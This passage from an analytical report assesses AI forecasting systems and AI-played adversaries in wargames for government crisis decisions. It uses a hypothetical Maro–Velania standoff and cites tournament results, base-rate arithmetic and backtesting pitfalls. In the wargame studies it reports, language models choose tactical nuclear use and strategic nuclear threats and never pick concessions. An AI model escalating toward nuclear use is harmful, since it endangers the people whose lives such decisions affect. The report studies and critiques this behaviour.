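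Neither 2026 result proves that the teams are equal. The spring interval is wide enough that the bots could be nearly five points worse, equivalent to giving about 47.6% to an outcome the professionals gave 50%. Even that gap would be far smaller than the one a year before. The improvement since mid-2025 is real, but the further change from spring to summer is small enough to be luck (p = 0.784).

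The professionals still did well as individuals. In spring, nine of the ten beat every bot, and in summer four did. The professionals also had the better score on 64% of the spring questions, which is more often than the average scores suggest, because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

A ministry that buys one AI forecaster should not expect it to be as accurate as the top ten combined. In spring the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professional team, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Wilson found no clear advantage for the professionals over the best bots, but most products marketed as AI forecasters are not among the best. Buyers need a scored record to identify the ones that are.

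Results by question type offer little support for the worry about yes-or-no formats. In spring the bots scored −2.51 on 63 yes-or-no questions and −5.02 on nine multiple-choice questions, but 3.47 on 21 questions that asked for a number. Metaculus warns that these samples are too small for firm conclusions.

In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. The near-tie between teams shows that a developer who combines several good systems can get close to professional accuracy earlier than that. It doesn't show that the projected date was too late, because the projection appears to concern individual models that all receive the same simple prompt.

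### The Metaculus Cup

An AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time in summer 2026. Hundreds of people and bots entered, and bots also took second and fifth place. The Hindustan Times reports that Jeffrey Liang built the winner alone in Texas, spending less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. If the win reflected skill rather than luck, a foreign ministry or its adversary could have a first-rate forecaster for a similar amount of money.

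Some of the AI programs' success in the tournament may have been luck. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports about fifty questions a season, and with hundreds of entrants, at least one is bound to do very well by chance. The strongest human forecasters may not have taken part. The scoring also rewards whoever is closest to the truth for longest, which favours a program that can check the news every hour.

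Rankings in the Cup can also mislead because most entrants leave at least a quarter of the questions unanswered. One of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants in the spring Cup. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the bot also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group.

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, calls recent tournament results "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". He is an experienced forecaster who argued in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions, and he has since changed his mind. He now works with Preseen, one of the AI companies in the Cup, so he too has an interest. His reason for changing is specific, though. A bot can do in half an hour the research that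 would take him a week. Preseen's, for example, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. He used to think that subjective judgement mattered more, but now suspects that people often use it as a substitute for analysis they don't have time to do.

That argument is convincing for an election with published results, but weaker for a decision that Velania's president keeps to himself.

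### Questions about hostile leaders

Metaculus includes geopolitics in FutureEval but doesn't report a separate score for it in the spring results. The ForecastBench announcement doesn't report a separate score for conflict either. Leaders therefore can't tell from these sources whether the best systems match professionals on political and military questions, or do slightly worse on them and compensate with better forecasts of company results and the weather.

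FutureEval's sample questions for spring asked how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public. The Cup's samples covered the price of oil, limits on data centres, an outbreak of hantavirus and an election in Nepal. None of these depends on a hostile leader's decision to use force. Metaculus lists 17 subject categories for FutureEval, so if it had divided the 99 shared spring questions equally among them, about six would have been on geopolitics, and even a perfect score on six questions would be very weak evidence of accuracy. The true number may be higher, but only some would have been about a hostile leader's choice, and fewer still about a choice that leader was trying to hide.

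Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) may eventually provide better evidence on politics. It sets AI forecasts from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch beside those of experts and the Metaculus community, and gives the AI systems' reasons. Readers can see the forecasts before the events resolve, so nobody can alter them afterwards to look more accurate. But the experts' forecasts cover only six events, and Bright Line Watch studies the health of American democracy, about which far more evidence is public than about the workings of an adversary's defence ministry.

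The tournaments are also short. FutureEval's spring questions all resolved within about five months, and the Cup lasts four. This is a bigger problem for deciding which ships to build than for forecasting a blockade within 90 days. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters were as reliable 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were 60 days ahead at separating events that would happen from those that wouldn't. No AI system has existed in its present form long enough to have a comparable record over several years. A forecaster at Mantic thinks people still forecast better than AI over such periods. This is an opinion, though a notable one from someone at an AI company.

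Leaders also ask conditional questions, which tournaments mostly avoid. Maro's prime minister wants to know how likely a blockade is if she invites an allied fleet into port, and how likely it is if she doesn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, based on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that in tests the institute ran about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The staff expected gradual improvement but still thought the systems were behind the top superforecasters.

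Suppose the system gives a blockade a higher probability if the prime minister invites the fleet. That could mean the fleet would provoke Velania, or that prime ministers invite fleets when a blockade is already likely. Only the first is a reason to keep the fleet away. Developers can try to separate the two explanations by holding other conditions constant, but Astral Codex Ten knows of no study of how well this works.

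### The record of statistical conflict models

Statistical models such as ViEWS forecast war directly, and researchers have tested them on thousands of country-months. The models reliably identify countries that will still be at war the next month. But countries at war one month are usually at war the next, so simply predicting that current wars will continue also identifies them reliably.

Suppose 25 of 200 countries are at war, and next month one war ends and another begins in a country that was at peace. A rule that always predicts no change would be right about 198 countries, or 99%, but would miss the only new war. Most entrants in the earlier ViEWS competition did worse than a no-change rule, which is discouraging because the rule can never predict a new war. PRIO's forecasts of battle deaths in Ukraine and Sudan in 2026 can be scored once the year is over, but a good result would only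 show that PRIO had correctly judged the intensity of two known wars.

*Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) notes that if a model predicts that Denmark will be relatively stable over the next two years and Niger relatively unstable, most policymakers will say they already knew that. A model may be excellent at distinguishing stable from unstable countries worldwide and still be useless for the few countries a government is unsure about.

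The language models' success on ForecastBench's dataset questions may have the same limit. Some of those questions come from ACLED's counts of violent events, and a system can do well on them by looking up recent counts and predicting that they will continue. Without separate scores, the headline result doesn't show whether any of these systems can anticipate violence in a place that has been peaceful.

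Balakrishnan and colleagues concluded in April 2025 that no AI system could "reliably and consistently predict geopolitical flashpoints". Their report was a joint project of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, and the Alan Turing Institute's security centre in Britain. They based it on three years of published work and on interviews, mostly from autumn 2024, with officials, academics and companies. They did not score any forecasts themselves, and their finding predates the jump in FutureEval results between mid-2025 and spring 2026, so it is not a reliable description of what the best systems can do now.

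Their reasons have held up better than the finding. The first is a shortage of examples. Meteorologists can learn about rare cyclones from data on ordinary storms, because a cyclone is an extreme version of one. Wars have no comparable supply of smaller versions, and in some regions nobody collects the data at all. The second reason is that a war can depend on one person's impulsive or opportunistic decision, which is hard to predict even with good intelligence. Better language models don't help with either problem unless they bring new evidence. The team therefore saw more promise in using AI to track signs of rising risk and to work out quickly what could follow after a shock.

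### Rhombus Power, Raven Sentry and the problem of false alarms

In the same report, Balakrishnan and colleagues present two operational successes as proof of AI's "clear advantages" in geopolitical forecasting: Rhombus Power's "reportedly accurate" prediction of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and Raven Sentry's work in Afghanistan. They cover both in a single sentence, based on accounts in the Associated Press and The Economist. That sentence includes no probabilities, dates or count of false alarms, so it supports only weak conclusions about either system.

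For Ukraine, the most useful missing fact is the probability the system gave in April 2021, when Russia had massed troops near the border but did not invade. If the system gave a high probability both then and the following winter, it was detecting troops, which satellites had already done. A low probability in April and a high one in the winter would be much more impressive. The comparison with human analysts also matters, because the US government publicly warned of an invasion weeks before it came, and a system that uses news reports could have repeated the warning.

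False alarms matter so much because attacks are rare. Suppose that in any given month there is a 1% chance that Velania will impose a blockade. Maro has a warning system that sounds an alarm in 90% of the months when a blockade is coming and in 10% of the months when none is. Over 1,000 such months:

- 10 months have a blockade, and the system sounds an alarm in 9 of them.
- 990 months have no blockade, and the system sounds an alarm in 99 of them.

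That makes 108 alarms, of which 9 are real. The chance of a blockade after an alarm is therefore about 8%, even though the company selling the system could truthfully advertise that it detects 90% of blockades. The system is still informative, since an alarm raises the estimated chance of a blockade from 1% to about 8%, and a month without one lowers it to about 1 in 900.

With the same detection and false-alarm rates, the meaning of an alarm depends entirely on how common the event is:

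| Chance of an attack in the period | Chance of an attack after an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 30% | 79% |

This is a reason for caution about generalizing from Afghanistan, where insurgent attacks were frequent, to Maro. If a district had a serious attack in 30% of weeks (an invented figure), roughly four out of five of this system's alarms would be right, and soldiers would come to trust it. But eleven out of twelve of the same system's alarms about a blockade would be wrong. Frequent attacks also allow a unit to check its system within a few months, which Maro cannot do.

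Maro's staff could make the system harder to trigger. For an alarm to mean an even chance of a blockade, they would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 0.9% without missing any more blockades, which is rarely possible. More realistically, a stricter setting might produce false alarms in 1% of quiet months but miss half the blockades. An alarm would then mean a 34% chance of a blockade.

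With the original setting, she could expect about 13 alarms in ten years, and 12 of them would be false. She could top up the fuel tanks after every alarm, because Maro will burn the fuel anyway. Calling up the reserves 13 times would be far more expensive, and by the fifth or sixth time many reservists might not come.

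## Do simulated adversaries behave like real ones?

Maro's prime minister needs to know whether the simulated president makes the decisions the real one would. Published studies mostly compare AI players with human players, with other AI players, or with experts' ideas of how a country behaves. Psychologists and forecasters have already given human stand-ins a harder test by comparing their decisions with those the real parties made.

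### Human role-players as a benchmark

*Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations* (Green, 2002) compared three ways of forecasting what the parties to six real conflicts decided. One group read descriptions of the conflicts and used their unaided judgement. Another was made up of game theorists, who study how rational players choose when each player's result depends on what the others do. A third group role-played the conflicts, and Green counted their final decisions as the forecasts.

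| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | 28% |
| Game theorists | 37% |
| Role-play | 64% |

Expertise did little to help people predict decisions in conflicts. In *Value of Expertise for Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2007), Green and Armstrong reported that experts using unaided judgement were right 32% of the time and novices 29%, while guessing would have scored 28%. The common advice to imagine oneself in the other side's position didn't help much either. In *Role Thinking* (2011), Green and Armstrong found that people who thought hard about each party's role did little better than chance. Groups who played the roles against each other were right 60% of the time on the same conflicts.

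Telling a single model to think like Velania's president resembles the method that failed, while having several AI agents argue and respond to each other is more like the one that worked. The benefit may not carry over from people to programs, though. The evidence for role-play is also limited, because much of it comes from the same two researchers, the participants chose from short lists of possible decisions, and many of the conflicts were strikes or business disputes. Still, the prime minister could usefully ask any vendor whether its simulation predicts decisions better than a room of students role-playing the conflict.

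A much higher accuracy, about 90%, is usually claimed for the bargaining model of Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist. The model takes experts' estimates of what each player wants, how much influence they have and how much they care, then simulates the bargaining to predict where the players will settle. The 90% figure goes back to an evaluation by Stanley Feder of the CIA. Outsiders can't check it properly because most of the forecasts and the estimates behind them are not public. In *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, Scholz, Calbert and Smith (2011) had to reconstruct parts of the method from incomplete published descriptions.

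Even if the 90% figure is correct, the accuracy may not all come from the model. Suppose experts place Velania's leaders on a scale from 0 (do nothing) to 100 (full blockade). The president is at 70 with an influence of 4, the defence minister at 90 with 3, and the finance minister at 20 with 2. The weighted average is (280 + 270 + 40) / 9, or about 66, before anyone has simulated any bargaining. If the model correctly predicts that Velania will end up at 65, most of its accuracy comes from the experts' numbers. A fair test would check whether the model predicts outcomes better than that average does.

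### AI players and human experts in the same crisis

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts, who played a wargame in 48 teams. The players advised the US president during a fictional crisis near Taiwan, where many Chinese militia boats faced an American carrier group. In the first move, they set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they responded to China's reaction after the weapon misfired and killed Chinese militiamen. The researchers gave the same briefing to three OpenAI models and had each simulate 80 games.

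The researchers checked whether the models chose each of 21 possible actions about as often as the human experts did. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. A match means only that the researchers found no statistically significant difference, and with 48 human teams they could easily have missed a modest one.

Counting matches also gives every action equal weight, so a simulation can agree with the experts on sixteen actions and still be wrong about the one that starts a war. GPT-3.5 had the most matches, but it was more likely than the other two models to fire on Chinese vessels.

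The conversations behind the decisions were less convincing. The simulated advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when told to, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Having the model write out a discussion first was a more realistic procedure, but it had mixed results. It made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about as aggressive as the human teams, but it made GPT-4o more aggressive than them and led all three models to choose more actions than people did.

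The most worrying result is that the researchers found no significant difference in what a team did when they described all its members as strict pacifists and when they described them all as aggressive sociopaths. *AI Arms and Influence* cites this study on differences between opponents, but this test varied the players' own characters. When the researchers changed China's posture from preserving the status quo to seeking escalation, all three models changed their responses, as the humans had. But playing a particular president requires a model to take on that person's character, which these models could not do.

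Those models are old, and newer ones may follow a character description better. Every player in the study, human or AI, was also on the American side, which is a larger limitation for anyone interested in Beijing. The study shows how well a model imitates American experts playing American officials, and a model could do that well without being able to imitate China's leaders.

### Too aggressive or too measured?

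Later simulations seem to contradict each other. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. They chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games included threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest option any model chose was to return to the starting line, which accounted for about 7% of actions.

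The George Mason University game had the opposite problem. In November 2025, the university's National Security Institute set fifteen defence attachés and other military representatives from NATO countries against a Russia played over five turns by an off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT (Wolfe, 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard.

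When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the simulated Russia blocked the way with armed coastguard ships, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage of the incident. It also sent underwater vehicles whose involvement it could deny. The attachés recognised this mixture of pressure and deniability as typically Russian. But the simulated Russia never made a nuclear threat or acted disproportionately, and one expert called it logical and measured, "two attributes not always linked to the Kremlin".

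The small Red-and-Blue demonstration in War on the Rocks, by Dustin League and William Dawson, produced both kinds of behaviour, depending on Red's orders.

Part of the conflict comes from how researchers count. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique of Payne's study on a discussion forum, points out that, by the study's own chart, no model chose nuclear strikes on military targets or anything worse in more than 11% of its actions. That is compatible with nuclear use in 95% of games, because each game gave the two players about 31 choices between them. If every choice had an independent 10% chance of being nuclear use, the share of games with at least one would be

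1 − 0.9³¹ ≈ 96%.

The choices were not independent, since each side reacted to the other, but the calculation helps explain why *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* reports so much less nuclear use. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and Scale AI asked eight models for a single recommendation in each of 76 crises. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. A 2% chance repeated over 31 choices would still lead to nuclear use in about 47% of games. A leader who is given a figure such as 95% or 2% should first ask what it is a percentage of.

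The studies also judge aggression against different standards. Payne compared his models with the record since 1945, in which no state has used a nuclear weapon in war. The reviewers at George Mason compared theirs with their own view of the Kremlin. The same model could be too aggressive by the first standard and too restrained by the second.

### What makes a simulated adversary escalate?

Even after allowing for these differences, the games produced different behaviour. Their designs offer some clues:

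| Game | Aim given to the AI player | Effect of escalating | Moves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Arms and Influence* | Lead a state in a high-stakes crisis, sometimes with a deadline | The side that escalates more gains territory | Menu of 30 | Tactical nuclear use in 95% of games |
| Wolfe | Pursue a set of Russian priorities | A penalty for risk | Free-form | Pressure short of open conflict |
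| War on the Rocks, first two versions | Players chose their own | No rule described | Free-form | Ways out of the crisis |
| War on the Rocks, third version | Red must settle the dispute on its own terms | No rule described | Free-form | Nuclear use |

#### The aim and the deadline

The clearest evidence suggests that how far a simulated adversary escalates depends on what the designers asked it to achieve. In League and Dawson's few runs, nuclear weapons were used only after Red's orders changed. Payne's results suggest the same. In his games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 typically went no further than nuclear posturing, and it lost every game. With a deadline, it typically reached threats of strategic nuclear attack or beyond, and won 75% of its games. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

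Alarming language alone had a weaker effect. The CSIS and Scale AI team added statements that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was an option. This raised the share of answers recommending nuclear threats or use by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek's model and about 4 points for two others. The other five models showed no significant change.

Instructions can also have unintended effects. Lamparth and colleagues tested their game with and without the president's three priorities: protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. Adding these priorities made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels. The model seems to have acted on the first two at the expense of the third. If Maro's staff tell their simulated president to "protect national honour and avoid war", they can't assume that the model will balance the two as the real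 president would.

#### The scoring rule

In Payne's game, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. A player who made a concession while the other side pressed on would lose ground faster. The models could see the results of all previous turns, so they could have worked this out even without reading the rule. That may be why the models used none of the eight concessions. Real leaders sometimes gain from a concession, for example by ending a costly blockade or keeping an ally, but this game had few ways to reward one.

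His game also included random accidents, which could only make an action more aggressive. There were 46 in 21 games, according to the forum critique. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, but in two of those GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser action and an accident raised it to the maximum. An accident could never cancel a launch or delay an attack, though real orders can fail in those ways too.

The George Mason designers' prompt included a penalty that averaged the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. Wolfe names this penalty as one likely reason for the simulated Russia's caution. Because the penalty is an average, it can discourage a move with a moderate risk of all three more than a move certain to bring NATO retaliation. On a scale from 0 to 1, a move with a 0.5 risk of each would get a penalty of 0.5, while one certain to bring NATO retaliation but with no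 risk of the other two would get only 0.33. Nobody knows whether the Kremlin weighs risks this way.

Scoring rules don't fully determine how far models escalate, though. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in one of Payne's scenarios, under the same rule about territory, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats within 16 turns.

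#### The list of moves

League and Dawson let their players write their own moves, while Payne's had to choose from a list. League and Dawson say they can't tell whether this difference or the missing objective explains why their first two versions stayed calmer than his games. A shortage of peaceful options can't explain Payne's result, because his models had eight concessions available and never chose one.

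The CSIS and Scale AI team tested the effect of a list more directly by adding "None of the above" to a sample of questions. The models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 28 of 72 answers on other nuclear questions. Two reviewers read the 40 alternatives the models proposed. For 28 of these, at least one reviewer thought the closest original option was the one the same model usually chose. Of the other 12 alternatives, eight moved towards restraint or cooperation and four towards force. So the list had some effect, but it did not make otherwise peaceful models aggressive.

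On arms control, the original choices were to cooperate or refuse, which left out an important option, cooperating with conditions. All 14 answers that rejected both choices proposed it. Most real bargaining consists of conditional offers, so a simulated Velania that can only accept or refuse may look far more stubborn than it would if the model could write "we'll withdraw the ships if you cancel the exercise".

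#### The training text

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the models' training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less writing covers how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Officials express their doubts in private, so a model trained on public text would learn the threats but not the doubts.

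This is a reasonable explanation, but Wolfe uses training text to explain the opposite result. In that account, models make rational, consensus-style decisions because they learn from a broad range of writing, much of it theoretical. Both effects could exist. But if training text can explain a reckless adversary and an overcautious one equally well, it can't be used to predict either, and researchers would have to vary the text to find out its effect. Training text also can't explain why the same model behaves so differently with and without a deadline.

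*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* cites *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) for the finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. This suggests that learned associations influence their recommendations. Translating a briefing could therefore change a staff's estimate of Velania's aggression.

Payne suspects that a later stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers, made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate until it faced certain defeat, but he can't confirm this without access to OpenAI's methods. Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on the study with the 214 experts, told Politico that researchers don't really know what causes the general pattern. "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation," she said, as quoted in Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*.

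#### The model and its generation

The George Mason team used an older model than Payne did, but the evidence doesn't support a simple trend of newer models being more aggressive. In the study with 214 experts, the oldest model was the most confrontational. Models available at about the same time also differ widely. In the CSIS and Scale AI crises, Baidu's ERNIE recommended nuclear threats or use in 8% of answers and Zhipu's GLM in 23%. Of the 28 possible pairs of models, 27 differed significantly.

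A model's behaviour in one format may be a poor guide to its behaviour in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use in those one-question crises, but its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of Payne's games. A buyer who had seen only the first result might have thought Claude inherently dovish. The two tests used different versions of the model, but the tasks also differed in almost every way.

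Even the same model given the same prompt may answer differently from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% some runs recommended a nuclear option while others didn't.

The models' advice also depends on which country they are advising. In otherwise identical crises, the eight models recommended nuclear threats or use in an average of 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This could reflect real differences in doctrine or just reputations in the training text. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, an earlier study with 400 scenarios, found that models were more likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States, Britain and France than when advising Russia or China. That study covers escalation broadly, while the first counts only nuclear options. An analyst trying to correct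 a simulated China for bias would still have to decide which finding to apply.

The player's aim and the scoring rule are the best-supported of these explanations, because both can account for restraint in one game and escalation in another. None of the studies properly isolates their effects. A better experiment would change one feature of Payne's game at a time, starting with the reward for escalating, and run each version hundreds of times. Until someone runs that experiment, a leader should treat a simulated adversary's aggression as partly the designer's choice.

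### Machines or states?

Panda and Reddie's more basic objection is that wargames exist to study human judgement, so a game in which AI plays every side provides data on AI. On this view, Payne's results may help developers understand their models, but they reveal little about a nuclear crisis between governments run by people. In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) describes some of what AI-only games lack. Human players, like real decision-makers, may hold grudges, prefer one colleague to another or forget what happened earlier.

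They are right about what the existing games show. Payne himself says that no one should use such simulations for strategic analysis without calibrating them against human reasoning. But the objection doesn't prove that a model can't predict what a government will do, because a stand-in can be useful without resembling the original in every respect. Green's role-players had no careers at stake and no history with the other side, yet they predicted the decisions in real conflicts much better than people who only thought about them.

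The students did have one advantage over a language model, since they shared ordinary human reactions to being threatened or insulted. A model may or may not have learned enough of those reactions from text.

### Plausible behaviour and accurate prediction

The George Mason team had no real Russian decisions to compare with those in its invented crisis, so it asked the attachés and four outside specialists on Russia whether the simulated behaviour seemed realistic. This tests *plausibility*, meaning whether informed people find the behaviour believable. A leader needs *predictive validity*, which means that the simulation's choices match what the real adversary later does more often than simpler methods' predictions do.

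A simulation can easily be believable without being accurate. Suppose Maro's staff run their simulation three times. In one transcript, Velania's president orders a quarantine. In another he lands troops on a small outer island, and in the third he accepts mediation and declares victory. Maro's best Velania experts might find all three entirely believable. At most one can be what he does next, so the prime minister can't use the experts' approval to decide which to prepare for.

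Language models are especially good at producing behaviour that experts find plausible. They are trained on books and articles about the countries they simulate, quite possibly including work by the experts who judge them. When a specialist recognises a typical Russian move, the model may simply be reproducing the specialist's own view of Russia. If that view is wrong, the simulation will be wrong in the same way, and the specialist's review will not catch the error.

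Experts' criticisms have the same weakness as their praise. The reviewers thought the simulated Russia was too rational, and they may well be right, since they could point to past flyovers and nuclear threats. But Russia might still act with restraint in a dispute over a drilling platform. Wolfe suggests making future versions of the model more erratic, which would satisfy the reviewers but might not make them more accurate. Green and Armstrong's experts, after all, did barely better than guessing when they predicted decisions themselves.

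Good reasoning does not guarantee an accurate forecast either. Payne's models had to predict their opponent's next move every turn, so his study is also a small test of forecasting, though the targets were machines. On the last turn of one game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would make an all-out conventional effort, arguing that it had a habit of making threats without carrying them out and would fear Gemini's much larger nuclear force. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, which an accident then turned into all-out nuclear war. Gemini's argument was coherent, drew on real evidence from 18 earlier turns, and might have satisfied an intelligence analyst.

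Plausibility has some value as a filter. If no expert can imagine Velania making a move, or the move depends on ships Velania doesn't own, the staff have good reason to look again. But this check works only if the right expert is present. In the Arctic game, the simulated Russia cited a maritime safety treaty to justify its exclusion zone, and only the Latvian attaché noticed that the treaty provides for no such zones. The simulated Russia also offered Poland better terms on gas shipments that Russia doesn't make.

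The attachés also found that the simulated Russia seemed to apply steady pressure whatever NATO did, a fault that matters more for a leader choosing between policies. The prompt adjusted the influence of Russian institutions after events, for instance adding 0.1 to the defence ministry's weight after a NATO attack, but these changes were too small to alter the simulated Russia's behaviour much. If Velania's stand-in sounds Velanian but behaves the same way whether or not Maro invites an allied fleet, the prime minister can't use it to decide whether to invite the fleet.

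A simulation that predicts nothing can still improve a plan. The false legal claim in the Arctic game forced the allies to work out how to answer it in public, and the staged footage divided those who wanted to keep pushing from those who wanted restraint. Maro's cabinet could likewise discover that its ministers disagree about firing on a coastguard ship, and settle the matter before one arrives. For the cabinet to benefit, the simulated move must be possible and awkward to answer, but Velania's president need not have thought of it.

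## Can forecasts of rare crises be validated?

Tournaments can test forecasts of elections and car sales because hundreds of such questions resolve every year. Crises that might lead to war are too rare to test this way, and their outcomes are harder to establish. A government can learn something about a forecasting system from indirect tests, but none of them can prove that the right probability is 2% rather than 0.5% or 6%.

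### Too few wars to count

Suppose a system gives a 2% chance of war to each of 50 independent crises, and none of them turns into a war. The record looks perfect, but very different rates could have produced it:

| True chance of war in each crisis | Chance of no war in 50 crises |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 78% |
| 2% | 36% |
| 6% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.5% |

Suppose a system gives each of 50 crises a 2% chance of ending in war, and all 50 end peacefully. If 2% is right, the chance of that record is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. If the true rate is 0.5%, the chance is 78%, so the record favours 0.5% over 2% by only about two to one. Researchers usually reject a rate if it would produce such a record less than 5% of the time, so any rate up to about 6% remains plausible. The true risk could therefore be three times the forecast. To rule out 2% by the same standard, a government would need about 149 crises in a row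 without a war. At five crises a year, that would take 30 years, longer than any company will keep selling the same model.

Average Brier scores can hide skill at forecasting rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a test in which half the questions are coin tosses and the other half are about events with a 5% chance. A system that forecasts every rare event perfectly but gives a 50% chance for every coin toss averages 0.125. A system that has no skill at rare events but cuts its score on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10. Lower scores are better, so a ministry that chose by average score would buy the system with no skill at forecasting rare events such as wars.

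A logarithmic score penalises a confident miss much more heavily, but it is also more sensitive to mistakes in recording what happened. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% when software looks up how questions resolved. If 0.5% of crises led to war and 1% of the peaceful ones were recorded as wars, about two-thirds of the recorded wars would not have happened.

### Many questions about one crisis

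A vendor might point out that its system answered 40 questions about the Velanian crisis alone, such as whether the navy would sail, the ambassador would leave or the price of oil would pass $100. But most of the answers depend on whether Velania's president has decided to use force. If the forecaster's errors on any two of the questions have a correlation of 0.5, the 40 questions contain about as much information as

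40 / (1 + 39 × 0.5) ≈ 2

independent ones.

Linked questions also reward forecasters that gamble. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the president will use force, and many questions depend on whether he does. An honest forecaster allows for both possibilities on every question and gets a middling score. One that assumes he will use force is equally likely to get a brilliant score or a terrible one. If ten companies compete and some gamble this way, the winner will probably be one that gambled and got lucky. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that no single event decides the ranking.

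### Outcomes that nobody can see

Suppose Velania's president plans a blockade for May, then cancels it because his admirals quarrel. The public record would show only that there was no blockade. An April forecast that put the chance of one at 70% would look wrong, even though it may have been a fair reading of his plans. If Velania opens its archives in thirty years, they might show whether it was.

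Successful warnings also make the record less reliable. Suppose a warning leads the prime minister to fill the fuel tanks and call up reserves, and Velania sees this and drops its plan. The warning was right, but it will look like a false alarm. Michael Handel, a scholar of strategic surprise, called this the *self-negating prophecy*. In the spring of 1973 Israel partly mobilised after warnings of an Egyptian attack, and no attack came. Whether Egypt had meant to attack is still disputed. The apparent false alarm made later warnings less convincing, and in October Egypt and Syria attacked.

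Successful responses to warnings can greatly lower a system's score. Suppose 20 of its 100 warnings concern real plans and the government's response stops 15 of them. The record will show 5 hits and 95 false alarms, so the system will seem to have been right 5% of the time instead of 20%. Leaving out the warnings the government acted on doesn't solve the problem, because the rest are the ones officials chose to ignore, presumably the least convincing.

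### Testing on past crises

Waiting for new crises is slow, so developers test their systems on old ones. In a *backtest*, they give the system only the information available before an event, ask for a forecast and compare it with the known outcome. The danger is leakage, where later information reaches the system. This can happen through the model's training data, its searches or the choice of questions.

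#### What the model remembers

A language model's training data probably includes the outcomes of famous crises, so some developers instruct the model to ignore them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this on nine models by telling them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Without that instruction, the models did much better on events from before their training data ended than on later ones. The instruction removed 48% of this advantage overall. It removed 91% in business but only 33% in politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the press covers elections and wars heavily.

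The older questions might just have been easier, so Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to January 2025, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data stopped in September 2024, had a worse score of 0.204. On events that neither model could have read about, GPT-5.1 was slightly better.

Reading a model's explanation won't reveal whether its forecast drew on facts from after the forecast date. Models trained to reason step by step kept later facts out of 98.8% of their explanations, yet recalling such facts improved their forecasts more than it improved those of other models. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes a stricter method, in which software splits the explanation into claims, dates each one and bases the forecast only on claims it can verify. That should help, but a model trained on data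 that includes the outcome could still pick out the early facts that point to it.

Testing a model only on events after its training data ended is safer, but the published cutoff date is approximate. GPT-4o's official cutoff was October 2023, yet when Paleka and colleagues told it that the date was November, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. It may have guessed, since newspapers had already reported plans for a meeting, but a margin of a few months after the published cutoff is still sensible.

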